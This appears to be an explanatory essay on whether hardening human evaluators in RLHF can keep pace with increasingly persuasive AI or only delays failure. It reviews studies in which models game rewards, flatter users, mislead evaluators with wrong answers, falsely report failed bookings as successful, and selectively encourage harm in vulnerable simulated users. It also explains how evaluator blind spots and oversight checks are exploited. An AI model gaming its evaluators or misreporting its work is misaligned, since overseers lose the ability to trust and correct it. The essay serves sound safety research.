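# Can human evaluators be protected against superhuman AI persuasion, or only for a time?

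## How human feedback is exploited, and what protecting it would have to achieve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's opinions of what the models produce. Usually, a developer shows these people, called evaluators or raters, two answers to the same question, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Developers still rely on it for qualities that no program can check, such as tact, clarity and sound advice.

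A well-known weakness of RLHF is that it trains models to gain approval, which is a stand-in for quality. If evaluators regularly overrate a certain kind of answer, the model can learn to produce more answers of that kind. Developers can try to prevent this by optimizing the model less strongly, limiting how much it may write to an evaluator, asking several people instead of one, or asking each person narrower questions. Such measures count as hardening, which means changing the evaluator, or what reaches the evaluator, to make false approval harder to obtain. People disagree about whether hardening can keep human feedback reliable even when models persuade better than any human does, or whether it only postpones the failure.

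### How people's judgments train a model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the standard procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model that only continues text and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it reliably replies to questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to change the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

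Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries. People cannot read them all, so developers train a second AI model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says people are asked to compare two answers instead of grading one partly because grades come out inconsistent. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. On a typical form, the evaluator marks a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and training usually keeps only which answer was preferred, not how strongly. The winning answer only has to look better than the other, and both may be wrong.

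To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If answers i and j have scores R(i) and R(j), an evaluator prefers i with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(R(i) − R(j)) / β)),

where β stands for how noisy the choices are. Equal scores give a probability of one half. With β = 1, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. Its output for a new answer is then the proxy reward, the number that training raises.

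Developers commonly raise the proxy reward in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, an update to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods apply optimization pressure, meaning they favour outputs with a high proxy reward. Researchers usually measure this pressure by the KL divergence, which is how far the resulting outputs have moved from those of the base policy (the model's behaviour before anyone optimized it for approval). For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 4 answers therefore amounts to 0.64 nats (a nat is a unit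 of information, about 1.44 bits), and keeping the best of 1,000 amounts to 5.9. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so that drifting far from the base policy lowers the total.

### True quality and two kinds of error

True quality is how good an output is by the standard the developers care about, whether or not an evaluator can see it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), assumes that someone could in principle find out an output's quality, even if it does not show at the time. In the agenda's example, a judge who only reads a program's code may have no idea whether it will run, but there is still a fact about whether it does. The assumption fits some tasks badly. Lambert compares two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish, and it is hard to say what an evaluator could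 get wrong about those. Evaluators can be exploited only when there is a fact for them to miss, so the danger is greater with code, medical advice or research than with poetry.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between true reward and proxy reward as true reward minus proxy reward. It uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimization shifts a model toward outputs that raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. Exploitation, the term that matters for hardening, means raising the proxy reward through the evaluator's errors instead of through true quality, and a model can do this without intending to.

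Suppose a model answers tenants' questions about their leases, and evaluators who have not read the leases score its answers from 0 to 10. The base policy writes three kinds of answer. Sixty percent are vague, with a true quality of 4, and evaluators give them 4. Thirty-eight percent are correct and mention an ambiguity in the lease. Their true quality is 8, but evaluators deduct a point for the caveat and give them 7. The remaining 2% are wrong but confident, and cite an irrelevant clause. Their true quality is 1, but evaluators do not look up the clause and give them 9. A developer draws n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score.

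| Answers drawn (n) | Confident wrong answers among those kept | Average score from evaluators | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 10% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 28% | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| 64 | 73% | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 98% | 9.0 | 1.1 |

A little selection helps because it weeds out vague answers. With more selection, the chosen answer is increasingly likely to be confident and wrong, since a large batch nearly always contains such an answer. From n = 23 onward, the developer would do better to pick an answer at random, even though the average score keeps rising. The calculation doesn't require the model to have a plan or any notion of an evaluator, because the model writes the same mixture of answers throughout. Reinforcement learning would push in the same direction by making the confident wrong answers more frequent. Lambert describes a real case of approval without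 merit. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful".

The damage in the lease example comes from everyone making the same mistake. Gao and colleagues analyze a different case, in which evaluators' scores vary randomly around the true quality. If the true quality X and the error Z are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score brings, on average, Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true quality. With equal variances, that is half a point. Averaging the scores of nine such evaluators cuts the error variance to a ninth and raises the gain to nine tenths of a point. Random error of this sort therefore makes selection less efficient, but true quality still rises with the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, true quality eventually fell as the score rose. They conclude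 that either the errors broke these assumptions or something other than noise caused the fall.

A systematic error is a mistake that evaluators make predictably on a certain kind of input. Averaging does not remove it. If one reader skips the clause and gives the wrong answer a score of 9, the average score from nine readers who all skip it and make the same mistake is also 9.

Researchers disagree about how much of human error is systematic. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preferences have low noise and high bias. UK AISI, by contrast, worries about systematic error and lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because evaluators can have low bias over an ordinary batch of answers and still make huge errors on a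 rare kind, which selection then makes common. In the lease example, the evaluators' average score for unselected answers is off by only 0.2 points, so the data would look excellent.

Some direct evidence also suggests that people fail to notice falsehoods. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people hold text conversations with AI and human persuaders. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Unlike evaluators, these survey participants were not told to check the claims, so a careful evaluator would probably do better.

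### Four kinds of hardening

Developers can limit optimization pressure by capping the KL divergence or the n in best-of-n, or by stopping training early. These limits make training less likely to amplify the evaluator's errors, but they don't correct any of them. In the lease example, the developer would stop at n = 5.

Bandwidth limits, such as a word limit, a fixed format or a delay between messages, restrict how much information a model can pass to an evaluator per judgment. Hackenburg and colleagues tried such a limit for a different purpose, holding an AI system to about 55 words per message and to human writing speed. Without the limit, it wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly.

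Aggregation combines several evaluators' judgments of the same output, so that one person's mistake does not determine the result. Developers can average the judgments or, as UK AISI suggests, give more weight to confident ones. This reduces the effect of errors that evaluators do not share.

Evaluators can score an answer on several narrow criteria instead of giving one overall verdict. Lambert reproduces a scoring sheet, or rubric, for a request to suggest five artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its criteria include whether the answer lists exactly five artifacts and whether each comes from a different culture. An AI model usually applies such rubrics, but people can use them too. An answer with only four artifacts then fails on the number, however much the reader enjoyed it.

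Each of these restricts the training, the message, the weight of one person's vote, or the question that person answers. A developer can also help evaluators judge better. UK AISI proposes experiments on giving evaluators more time, letting them discuss an answer before rating it, letting them question the model, and providing weaker AI systems as assistants. Some of this belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to reward the right behaviour on tasks too hard for people to judge efficiently.

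Training evaluators and limiting the model's answers fail in different ways. A lease evaluator who learns to look up every clause will mark down the confident wrong answer and can still use everything in the good one. But the evaluator's skill has to keep up with the model's, and once the evaluator stops making one mistake, further selection will favour answers that exploit another. A word limit requires no skill from the evaluator, but it restricts useful and misleading content alike, so it may remove the evidence that would have exposed a false claim along with the claim itself.

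### The margin

A developer needs a proxy reward to stay reliable only for as long as it takes to train a useful model, not under unlimited optimization pressure. The margin is the difference between the amount of pressure at which approval stops tracking true quality and the amount that a useful model requires. It exists only if the second amount is smaller.

True quality in the lease example peaks at n = 5 or 6. If the product needs an average quality of 6.5, n = 3 is enough, since it gives 6.7, and the developer has a small margin. If the product needs 7.5, no amount of selection can reach that, so the developer has no margin.

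Experiments in a simplified setting have located the upper end of the margin. Gao and colleagues found that under best-of-n the true reward follows the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the KL divergence is α²/4β², and then falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write K for the KL divergence that a developer allows and K\* for the point past which true reward declines. In their notation, the margin is K\* minus the K that a useful model requires.

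KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing training methods. Gao and colleagues report that reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n does for a similar effect, and that a small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. A margin measured this way therefore has to refer to a single training method.

A more serious limitation is that neither study used human judgment as the standard of truth. In both, a large reward model stood in for the humans and smaller reward models learned from its choices. Both studies treated the large model's scores as correct, so they measure how far the smaller models depart from the judgments they imitate. Hardening mostly concerns how far those judgments depart from true quality, and that gap would remain even if a reward model predicted evaluators perfectly. The shape of the curve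 is a reasonable guide to what to expect with human evaluators, but the numbers do not apply to them.

Hardening can affect the margin in several ways. Better evaluators raise the upper end. A cap on optimization pressure keeps training inside the margin without moving either end, so it helps only where a margin exists. Some measures make matters worse by raising the lower end. For example, if a model may explain its work in at most ten words, evaluators may no longer recognize a good answer, and a useful model then takes more training or never emerges. The competitiveness cost of the protection is the usefulness, speed or money the developer gives up for it.

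### Scaling and delay

The disagreement over hardening is about what happens to the margin as models improve, especially at persuasion. A superhuman persuader is a system that changes people's judgments more effectively than the best human persuaders under the same conditions. It need not be able to convince any person of any claim. Hackenburg and colleagues made such a comparison by asking people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human, and rate it again. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters who were paid to prepare and offered cash prizes. AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, so current models already meet the definition for conversations of this kind.

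The phrase "under the same conditions" matters because an AI system can be a superhuman persuader under some conversation rules but not others. When the experimenters held an AI system to human message length and writing speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. A system might also be a superhuman persuader on policy questions but not when defending its own answer to an evaluator.

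Write c for a model's capability, persuasion included. Someone who says that evaluators "can be protected" may then mean any of these:

- One fixed protection keeps the margin positive at every c. An example would be a message format so narrow that nothing within it can mislead, whoever writes it, but still wide enough for evaluators to recognize good work.
- No single protection works forever, but at every c developers can find one that keeps the margin positive, at a cost they can go on paying.
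- The margin stays positive up to some level of capability, and above that level no protection that developers could afford keeps it positive.

Scaling covers both a fixed protection that always works and a growing protection that remains feasible. Delay is the claim that protection works only up to some level. All three claims imply that some protection works on today's models, so finding one does not help us choose between them. We can distinguish them by measuring how the margin and the resources needed to maintain it change as c rises.

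Whether a developer can afford the protection matters a great deal, and a result by Aouad and colleagues illustrates why. In their model, the most that a developer can gain in true reward is σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the optimization pressure in nats, M is the number of human comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the fraction of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, more pressure raises this limit only if there are also more comparisons. One more nat of useful pressure then takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and ten more nats take about 22,000 times as many. The result concerns a shortage of data, not persuasion, but it is an example of a remedy that exists at every level of pressure and soon becomes too expensive to use. A sensible test of affordability is whether protection takes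 up a roughly constant share of what a developer spends on training. If the share has to keep growing, the developer will at some point stop paying, and scaling up the protection will only have delayed its failure.

### Hard cases for the definitions

If a fixed rule allowed the model only one reply to every question about a lease, "Please consult a lawyer," no model, however persuasive, could use that reply to win approval it does not deserve. But no amount of training under this rule would produce a useful model, so the definition of the margin excludes the rule.

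Aouad and colleagues cite a theorem by Skalse and others (2022) that a proxy reward is immune to hacking only if it is trivial, leaving nothing to choose between, or ranks a model's possible behaviours in the same order as the true reward. Scaling requires less than total immunity, since the proxy has to hold up only under the pressure that a useful model requires. A rule that allows only the answers "yes" and "no" is less extreme than leaving nothing to choose between. It passes at most one bit per judgment, which may be enough for "Does this program halt on the test input?" but is far too little for reviewing a contract, so whether the rule leaves a margin depends on the task.

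A margin might also stay positive forever but halve with each generation of models. This technically meets the definition of scaling. But a developer knows the upper end of the margin only roughly, and once that uncertainty is larger than the margin, staying inside it is a matter of luck. Such a case counts as delay unless measurement improves as fast as the margin shrinks.

A protection might fail at some level of capability only after developers have found something better than human judgments and stopped training on them. Under the definitions, this still counts as delay, because the label describes how the margin behaves, not whether the failure does harm. Whether it does harm depends on whether it comes before the replacement. Lambert reports that AI feedback already stands in for human feedback in much of the field, but expects that it will never completely replace human data, even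 for evaluation. If that is right, developers cannot count on human feedback becoming unnecessary before a protection fails.

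## The argument that fixed protections lose ground as models improve

The case for delay starts with a protection that developers set up once and then leave alone, such as a word limit, a scoring sheet or a training course for evaluators. It has four premises:

1. Evaluators make systematic errors.
2. Optimization finds these errors and makes the outputs that exploit them more common.
3. A more capable model can reach more of the errors.
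4. A fixed protection covers only some of them.

If all four hold, each new generation of models can exploit more of the errors that the protection leaves open, and the margin shrinks. Researchers have often tested whether evaluators err systematically and whether optimization finds those errors. They have much less evidence on how capability changes the number of errors a model can exploit, and the choice between scaling and delay depends mostly on that.

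### Evaluators make systematic errors

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues studied preference data published by the AI company Anthropic and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues observed another regular mistake among programmers checking AI-written code. The programmers averaged 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers, so a program that failed only on large numbers would pass nearly every time.

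Evaluators make some errors because they see only part of a model's behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that, under certain conditions, this guarantees that RLHF will produce a model that exaggerates its performance, goes to excessive lengths to justify its behaviour and impress evaluators, or does both. It also shows that developers can sometimes still work out what people want from their feedback, provided they know what the evaluators missed and account for it.

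The best objection to this premise is that neural networks learn well from very bad labels. A network trained to read handwritten digits still does well when every correct label is accompanied by twenty random ones, as long as the correct label stays slightly more common overall than any single wrong one. Language models can be just as robust to errors in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. In one of these studies, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the mathematics questions in training, and the model still scored 72% on a test, against 76% with correct rewards. On this evidence, biased human ratings should reduce performance only slightly.

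Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered this in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly also learns their errors. The digit experiment works because the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image. When people share a misconception, the most common label is wrong, and training on more data only reinforces the error.

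Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the difference directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a grader that had the right answers, and deliberately added errors to its grading. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Even a grader that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and another found a way to fool the language detector.

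False approvals did far more damage. When the grader approved any answer containing the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The model had started writing computer code and making up the output. When the approved word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%, because a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum. Learning stopped once the grader approved nearly every answer. The initial error rate predicted these results poorly, since accuracy could collapse completely even when that rate was very low.

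These results support a narrower version of Yudkowsky's reply, in which the dangerous errors are false approvals that a model can reliably trigger. Consistent harshness and erratic leniency are much less harmful. Gupta and Joshi note that a trigger word that worked only half the time was not exploited. Wrong answer keys, which a model cannot trigger, are between these in harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that real labelling errors are often systematic. When they used a model's own wrong answers as the key, it lost 1.5 points of accuracy with a tenth of the keys wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

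All of these graders were programs, and a magic word is a cruder weakness than people are likely to have. The experiments show how a shared blind spot causes harm, but they did not measure how many blind spots human evaluators have.

### Optimization finds the errors

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a bad habit more common. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(w × score), where w is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A habit, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, therefore becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(w × score) is higher among answers that show the habit than among those that don't.

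Under weak optimization, a habit spreads if the answers that show it score higher on average than those that don't. Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter most, so a habit that usually loses points can still spread if a few of the answers that show it score extremely well.

In the lease example, the formula raises the share of confident wrong answers from 2% to 10% at w = 0.5, 27% at w = 1 and 74% at w = 2. Average true quality rises from 5.5 to 6.4 at w = 0.5, then falls to 5.9 at w = 1 and 2.8 at w = 2. Best-of-n produces the same pattern. The size of the change also depends on how often the base policy shows the habit, so this kind of optimization cannot spread a habit the base policy never shows.

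Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often did score agreement above correction, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

The best-known test with human evaluators is the main experiment by Wen and colleagues. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and another to solve programming problems from the APPS benchmark. For each story question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the story, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

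| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's headline increases in false approvals, 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS, are in percentage points. In relative terms, false approvals rose by about 60% in both cases. The models hardly got better at the tasks. The evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they had not become careless. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

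Later work has weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was given none of the story. Neither it nor the model being trained could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward little except a plausible argument. When the researchers supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training, with no sign of exploitation.

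The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but exploitation did not return, so the missing text cannot fully explain the exploitation. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). Such a tight limit may itself have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read code that misled the students.

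Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten inputs, and that a reward model that isn't shown the story imitates evaluators who have no time to read it. The second point has some merit, because people judging superhuman work may be in a similar position. But a highly capable model would usually know the right answer, whereas the model in the experiment usually could not. The study is best read as showing what training does when a model cannot succeed honestly.

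*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines approval from users instead of paid evaluators. The researchers trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed. In another setting, users talked about their problems as they might with a therapist, and only 2% rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognize those users from notes on their character, and it encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change.

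The simulated users rewarded harm because the researchers had instructed them to, so we cannot infer from the study how many real people would do the same. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer, which makes it hard to target that person's weaknesses.

Later evidence from real products points the same way. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the earlier study, but they accept that optimizing for user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers earned the top rating. In one of its benchmarks, empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more common.

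Training does not find every error, however. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Egashira and colleagues found that rare triggers tended to die out when they appeared alongside bad work, because correct answers won approval more often. The premise should therefore be limited to errors that the base policy sometimes hits by chance and that earn more reward than honest work.

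### More capable models and the errors within reach

Training can reinforce a misleading answer only if the model sometimes produces it, and weak models often cannot. A bad programmer's mistakes show up in the simplest test, while a good programmer can write code that fails only in a case nobody checks. Gupta and Joshi cite an example in which a model was too weak to produce the pattern that would have fooled its grader.

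Their survey also contains the most direct evidence for the premise. An automatic grader without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Nobody had trained the models against this grader, so strong models' mistakes seem harder to spot even without pressure to hide them. Shapira and colleagues also cite several studies in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size.

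Stronger models make fewer mistakes, though, and the number of mistakes matters as much as the share that the grader approves. Suppose the weak model is wrong half the time and the strong one a tenth of the time. With the grader's figures, approved wrong answers make up 16% of the weak model's output and 8% of the strong model's. On the same set of tasks, a fixed grader can therefore approve fewer wrong answers overall even as it catches a smaller share of them. This benefit disappears if developers give stronger models harder tasks, which is usually why they build them.

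Some experiments found no increase in vulnerability with model size. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of model and found that size hardly affected how far optimization could go before true reward fell. OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weak ones and found that larger students copied fewer of the weak teacher's mistakes. Neither result settles the matter, because the first experiment used a reward model in place of people, and the second trained students to imitate labels, not to win approval. Still, the second shows that a capable learner can sometimes work out what a fallible teacher meant.

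Researchers have yet to train a series of increasingly capable models against the same human evaluators, with the same protection, and count the false approvals for each model. Even for automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi write that no one has directly measured how much ordinary audits understate the false approvals that arise during training.

### Errors that a fixed protection leaves open

Protections usually work well against the errors they were designed for. In one study in the same survey, researchers trained an AI judge to reject meaningless strings that had fooled it. The average number of false approvals during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

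Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking. After one failed request for film festival tickets, it suggested that watching so many subtitled films might be tiring. The filter was meant to remove harmful replies, and this one looked like considerate advice.

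Shapira and colleagues derive a more exact remedy, a penalty for agreement that changes the reward only as much as needed to stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing. To use this penalty, developers must know which habit they want to suppress and be able to detect it reliably. It would not prevent the confident wrong answers to tenants, because the tenants had not stated any belief.

A fixed protection can sometimes rule out a whole class of errors. Gupta and Joshi describe models that earned rewards on logic puzzles by listing the expected labels without finding the rule behind them. Checking whether the answer still worked after the puzzle's details were renamed kept the gap between proxy and true reward close to zero. The researchers did not need a list of known tricks, because the check tested the property they wanted.

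Such checks are easiest to build for tasks with a precise definition of success, and even then they depend on the definition being right. A proof checker can confirm that a mathematical proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Developers use human evaluators mostly for tasks where nobody has a precise definition of success. The premise is plausible for those tasks, although a protection has to cover only the errors that a model can reach while staying inside the margin.

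### An attempt to prove that coverage must fall

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to derive the decline mathematically. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect the duties that their employer cannot measure. The paper has five axioms:

- The quality of an output has N separate dimensions, and N is at least 2.
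- Evaluation covers only K of these dimensions, fewer than N.
- Training works, in the sense that the model's effort responds to what evaluation rewards.
- The model has a finite amount of effort, B, to divide among the dimensions.
- With T tools that it can combine, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact.

The developer values dimension i at wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ if it covers that dimension. The model behaves as if a dimension were worth λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ when the evaluation covers it and (1 − λ)wᵢ when it doesn't. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model's behaviour depends on the evaluation rather than on aims it already shares with the developer. Effort on each dimension has diminishing returns.

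The distortion theorem follows fairly directly. Uncovered dimensions count for less, relative to their value, than covered ones. The model therefore puts too little effort into them and produces less total value than it could have with the same effort.

To see how much this establishes, suppose answers about leases have two equally valuable dimensions: clarity, which evaluators check and reward at its true worth, and accuracy, which they do not check. Let λ be one half and let quality be the square root of effort. Clarity then counts for 1 and accuracy for 0.5, so the model spends 80% of its effort on clarity and 20% on accuracy, which produces 5% less total value than an even split. A more capable model with twice as much effort to spend puts twice as much into accuracy, and the loss is still 5%.

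The theorem proves that some distortion will persist, but not that it grows as models become more capable. Evaluators in this model judge clarity correctly but do not judge accuracy at all. The harm comes from this omission, not from persuasive answers that deceive evaluators into believing something false.

A second theorem does concern growth. Wang and Huang assume that each dimension costs at least a fixed amount to evaluate. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the covered fraction K/N tends to zero. They consider such slow growth in spending normal, because adding a tool costs about the same each time, while checking how it works with every existing tool costs more with each addition. If a tenth of all pairs of tools interact and evaluators can afford to check one dimension per tool, they cover 69% of the dimensions with ten tools, 17% with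 a hundred and 2% with a thousand.

The proof is sound, but the result depends on the number of quality dimensions growing quadratically with the number of tools. If each tool works with at most ten others, there are never more than six dimensions per tool, however many tools there are, and the same spending always covers at least a sixth of the dimensions. Wang and Huang defend their axiom by arguing that it would be pointless to combine tools that never interact. But this doesn't rule out systems where each tool interacts with only a few others, which software engineers deliberately aim for to keep large systems manageable.

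Low coverage also does not necessarily mean severe distortion. Wang and Huang cite their distortion theorem to claim that it does, but the theorem does not show that the loss increases as coverage falls. That depends on how the rewards change. The table extends the lease example to many equally valuable dimensions and compares two cases. In the first, each checked dimension always earns the same reward. In the second, the total reward always equals the combined value of all the dimensions, so each checked dimension earns more when fewer are checked.

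| Tools | Dimensions checked | Value lost, same reward per checked dimension | Value lost, total reward kept up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 17% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.9% | 73% |

If the reward per dimension stays the same, the loss nearly vanishes at very low coverage, because the few checked dimensions draw little effort away from the rest. But if developers maintain the total reward at low coverage, the model neglects almost everything that evaluators do not check. Developers who want a narrow evaluation to have a strong effect on training are probably closer to the second case, though the axioms do not require it.

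Evaluators can avoid checking every pair of tools by judging the finished result as a whole, as long as the score falls when something goes wrong on any dimension. An evaluator who can see whether a trip was booked correctly does not need to inspect how the calendar and the payment system worked together. Wang and Huang reject this approach because, they argue, a single score covers only one dimension. In their own model, however, an AI that maximizes a single score equal to the total true value of the work will divide its effort perfectly.

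Wang and Huang discuss persuasion only in the last part of their paper. They conjecture that above some level of capability a model will spend effort on making its work harder to judge, and that further improvements could then leave the developer worse off. Their analysis assumes that the effective coverage of evaluation never rises as models become more capable. This is close to the premise that stronger models can reach more errors, so the conjectures are not independent evidence for that premise. Wang and Huang call the assumption plausible but not undeniable, and they have not verified a condition that a full proof would need.

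### Protections that stay fixed and protections that grow

The argument is a good reason not to rely on a protection that never changes for tasks where evaluators cannot see everything that matters. Developers build such a protection around the errors they know about, and further training or a stronger model can expose others. Success with earlier models is weak evidence that the protection will work on the next one, because the earlier models may have been unable to produce the answers that would have fooled the evaluators. The argument is much weaker against a fixed protection that tests the desired property directly, as the check on the logic puzzles did.

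The argument leaves open whether every fixed protection eventually fails. The number of errors within reach could grow with each generation of models but level off, leaving a smaller but lasting margin. A margin of 8 nats that fell to 6, then 5, then 4.5, with each drop half the last, would never fall below 4. The theorems and experiments do not show how fast the margin shrinks for human evaluators, or that it eventually reaches zero.

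The conclusion no longer follows from the four premises if developers improve the protection along with the model. The premises imply that a stronger model has more errors to exploit, but not that new ones appear faster than developers can fix them. In Wang and Huang's result, too, coverage need not fall if spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. They consider such spending unsustainable, but that judgment assumes a minimum cost for each check, and the cost could fall if AI systems did some of the checking.

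Even Yudkowsky grants, in MIRI's list, that human science could solve every difficulty on it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He disputes only that people are on course to do so in time. For protections that grow, the disagreement is therefore about how quickly developers can find and fix new errors, and what it takes to keep doing so.

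## Limiting how strongly a model is optimized for approval

A cap on optimization pressure is the easiest protection to adjust as models improve, because a developer can tighten it by changing one number. The cap must be loose enough to train a useful model but tight enough to keep exploitation rare, and the developer may have to find a new value for the next model.

### KL divergence as a budget

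The KL divergence is the average, over the optimized model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under that model and its probability under the base policy. If the two models behave identically, the result is zero. If the optimized model always gives an answer that the base policy gave once in 10,000 times, the result is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. For a one-in-100 answer, it is 4.6 nats. A cap on the divergence therefore restricts a shift toward answers that were rare under the base policy more than a shift toward common ones.

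Giving the rare answer only some of the time requires much less KL divergence from the base policy than always giving it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the divergence at about a × ln(a/q), where q is how often the base policy gives the answer and a is how often the optimized model does, with a much larger than q. If q is one in 10,000 and a is one in ten, the divergence is about 0.7 nats.

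Best-of-n selection approaches such a limit slowly as n grows. Its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 4.5 nats for n = 256. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off while this bound keeps rising. The same happens in the lease example, which has only three kinds of answer. The divergence there cannot exceed 3.9 nats, the value reached when the model always gives the confident wrong answer, but the bound is 4.3 nats for n = 200.

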